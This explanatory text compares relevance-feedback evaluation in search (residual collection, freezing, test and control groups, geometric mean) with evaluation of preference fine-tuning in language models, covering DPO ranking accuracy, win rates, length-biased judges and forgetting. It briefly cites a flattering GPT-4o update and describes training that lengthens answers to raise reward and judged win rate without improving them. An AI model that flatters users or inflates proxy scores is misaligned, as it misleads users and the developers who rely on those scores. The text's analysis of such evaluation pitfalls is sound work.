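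On real queries, the evaluation methods can lead to different conclusions about whether feedback helps. Ruthven and Lalmas tested one feedback technique on Associated Press articles from 1988. Each of four rounds used 50 new documents and added six terms to the query.

| Evaluation method | Change in average precision |
|---|---|
| Full freezing | +2.9% |
| Residual collection, dropping finished queries | −77.0% |
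| Residual collection, keeping their last scores | −25.0% |
| Test and control groups | +21.5% |

By the fourth round, the system had used 200 documents for each query, but the average query had only 35 relevant ones. Once a query has no relevant documents left in the residual collection, it can't receive a score. Dropping such queries leaves the ones the system struggles with, so the 77% fall doesn't mean feedback ruined a typical search. Keeping each finished query's last score reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

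Salton and Buckley made a fairer comparison by scoring the original query on the same reduced collection. This works for only a few rounds, because very few relevant documents soon remain. With freezing, improvements in later rounds count for less, because more of the relevant documents have fixed ranks. Bi and colleagues used freezing in their experiments on repeated feedback. It suits such experiments because it counts what the user saw in each round, but it could understate how much the final query improved.

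Test and control groups are probably best for comparing update rules, because every relevant document in the second half can move up or down the ranking. But a random split may divide the relevant documents unevenly, and Ruthven and Lalmas had to leave out two queries for this reason.

### Averages that hide failures

Average scores can mislead even when the score for each query is valid. For example, pseudo-relevance feedback can raise MAP while roughly a quarter of queries drift. In *Accounting for Stability of Retrieval Algorithms using Risk-Reward Curves*, Collins-Thompson (2009) compared two expansion methods that both raised MAP by about 33%, but one lost far fewer relevant documents on the queries that expansion harmed.

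In the following example, MAP rises by a third even though two of the four queries collapse.

| Query | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **MAP** | **0.25** | **0.33** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.22** | **0.10** |

The geometric mean of average precision for n queries is:

( AP₁ × AP₂ × … × APₙ )^(1/n)

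The geometric mean of the query scores depends on ratios, so a tenfold fall on one query cancels a tenfold rise on another, however low the scores are. A single score of 0 would make the mean 0, so researchers first replace any score below 0.00001 with 0.00001. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2005) introduced this measure to give more weight to the queries with the worst results.

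The choice of mean can change which system looks better. In TREC's *Robust track results*, one RMIT University run has a higher MAP than another (0.2239 versus 0.2182) but a lower geometric mean (0.1166 versus 0.1293).

A simpler measure is the number of queries helped minus the number hurt, which is 2 − 2 = 0 in the example. It reveals widespread harm but not its severity, because a fall from 0.20 to 0.19 counts as much as a fall from 0.20 to 0.02. Researchers therefore also plot how many queries changed by each amount.

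These measures can also miss harm. *Comparing the Robustness of Expansion Techniques and Retrieval Measures* (Tomlinson, 2006) reports 22 experiments with pseudo-relevance feedback, and the geometric mean rose in every one. In a test with 48 short Hungarian queries, it rose from 0.128 to 0.188. About half of that rise, on a logarithmic scale, came from one query whose average precision increased roughly 8,000-fold from almost zero.

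Average precision rose on 40 of those queries and fell on 5, so helped minus hurt was 35. But the first relevant document moved up on only 8 queries and down on 9. Feedback therefore helped people who wanted many relevant documents, but on balance it did not help people who needed just one.

### Training pairs and new answers

In preference fine-tuning, the closest equivalent of the ranking effect is a better score on the training pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Search feedback almost automatically moves known documents up, but DPO often fails to put even its training pairs in the right order. When its validation loss was lowest, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had corrected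 less than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly.

The DPO loss can fall without correcting a pair because it measures progress since the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is higher than the chosen answer's by c. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if:

loss ≤ −log σ( βc )

If β is 0.1 and the rejected answer starts out four times as likely as the chosen one, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.626 for the two to become equally likely. But the log-probabilities of long answers can easily differ by 20, and then the loss has to fall to 0.127. If they differ by 50, it has to fall to 0.007.

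Developers often report a different figure, reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has become more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. If the chosen answer's probability rises from 1% to 2% while the rejected answer's falls from 4% to 3%, the pair is correct under reward accuracy but incorrect under ranking accuracy, because the chosen answer is still less probable.

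But low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model is bad, because longer texts have lower probabilities and chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones. Four widely used models ranked 40% to 42% of the pairs in one dataset correctly, but 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

A win rate evaluates a model's written answers by how often a judge prefers them to another model's. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 answers. At first, both rose. As the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline. This result shows that a model can get better at ranking pairs while its writing gets worse, though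 it comes from one small model and one dataset.

A larger or fresher set of pairs wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example in which pairs come from the model's current answers. One model has a DPO loss of 0.51 and a win rate of 54% over the original model, while another has a worse loss, 0.78, but a win rate of 67%. The loss and the win rate give different weights to the same improvements, because the loss also depends on how the original model ranked the answers.

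The gap between the chosen and rejected answers can also be misleading. In the earlier example with "No" and "Never", the gap doubled while the probability of the chosen answer fell from 94% to 12%. Developers can detect this by tracking each answer's probability. But if the chosen answer has become less likely, they still need to sample new answers, because the probability may have moved to equally good ones.

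Sampling new answers to the training prompts is the closest equivalent of test and control groups, because the prompt (the query) stays the same and only the answers (the documents) are new. Testing on new prompts is harder, since the model must also apply what it learned to other requests. A developer needs both tests, because a model that improves only on the training prompts has learned something that doesn't generalise. Gains on the training pairs are worthless if the model improves on neither test.

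### Judges that share the reward model's biases

New answers can still receive misleading scores if the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model. Suppose both prefer longer answers, and training makes a model's answers longer without making them better. When two answers are equally good, the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. If the trained model's answer is longer in 90% of comparisons, its win rate is:

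0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

The reward and the win rate both rise, so they seem to confirm each other. Adding more prompts makes the 58% more precise but no more meaningful. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

To test a judge for a suspected bias, such as a preference for longer answers, a developer can pad good answers with useless detail and count how often the judge prefers the padded versions. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this known bias with a length adjustment. Neither method helps with a bias that nobody has thought of, though a different judge may reveal it if that judge doesn't share it. Chen and colleagues call human win rates the gold standard, but these are expensive and depend on who the raters are.

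### Prompts that got worse

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate doesn't show how many prompts got worse. Suppose one new model beats the old one 60% of the time on every prompt. Suppose another always wins on 60 prompts out of 100 and always loses on the other 40. With one answer per prompt, both have an expected win rate of 60%. Telling them apart requires sampling several answers to each prompt. The second model may be unacceptable if the 40 prompts it loses on are all medical questions.

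When answers are simply right or wrong, the number of questions helped minus the number hurt only gives the change in accuracy, so a developer needs the two counts separately. For example, if 15 questions in 100 change from wrong to right and 10 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports both counts for multiple-choice questions, with a correction for guessing. Without that correction, a model that guesses among four options would be right before training and wrong afterward on about 19% of questions (0.25 × 0.75), even if training had no effect on what it knew.

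*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through reinforcement learning with GRPO. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. The accuracy curve didn't show that new failures were increasingly offsetting new successes.

Some of that climb could be chance, however. A model that solves a problem half the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in ten checks, and it will still fail the next check half the time. The count of "once solved, now wrong" can therefore grow even if the model's ability stays the same. For the training problems, the researchers used a stricter test, which counts a problem as mastered only if the model solves it on every one of several attempts. A later score of 12 out of 16 shows a partial loss that a single attempt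 could miss.

Developers can apply the same idea to preference fine-tuning by scoring several answers to each prompt before and after training. They should also compare two batches of answers from the old model, because any apparent regressions between those batches are noise.

### Which search measures carry over?

Measures that need only a score for each query can be applied directly to prompts. Other measures assume a fixed collection in which researchers know every relevant document, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of good answers.

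| Search measure | Use with language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers of queries helped and hurt | Unchanged, with prompts in place of queries |
| Geometric mean | Unchanged for scores between 0 and 1 |
| Precision | Unchanged, as the share of sampled answers that are good |
| Test and control groups | Adapted, by testing on new answers and new prompts |
| Recall and average precision | Only with a fixed list of answers for each prompt |
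| Residual collection and freezing | Only with a fixed list of answers for each prompt |

When a model fails every attempt at a prompt, the geometric mean depends heavily on the lowest score allowed. Suppose four prompts each have a success rate of 0.5, and one of them falls to 0. The geometric mean falls to 0.19 if the lowest allowed score is 0.01, but to 0.03 if it is 0.00001. A developer should therefore choose this limit before seeing the results.

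Removing judged answers, as in a residual collection, doesn't work well when a model writes its own answers, because it can repeat a judged answer in slightly different words. Freezing has no equivalent, because newly written answers have no earlier ranks to keep. A developer could avoid both problems by writing a fixed list of answers to each prompt and having the model rank them by probability. But that would test how well the model ranks answers, which can improve while the answers it writes get worse.
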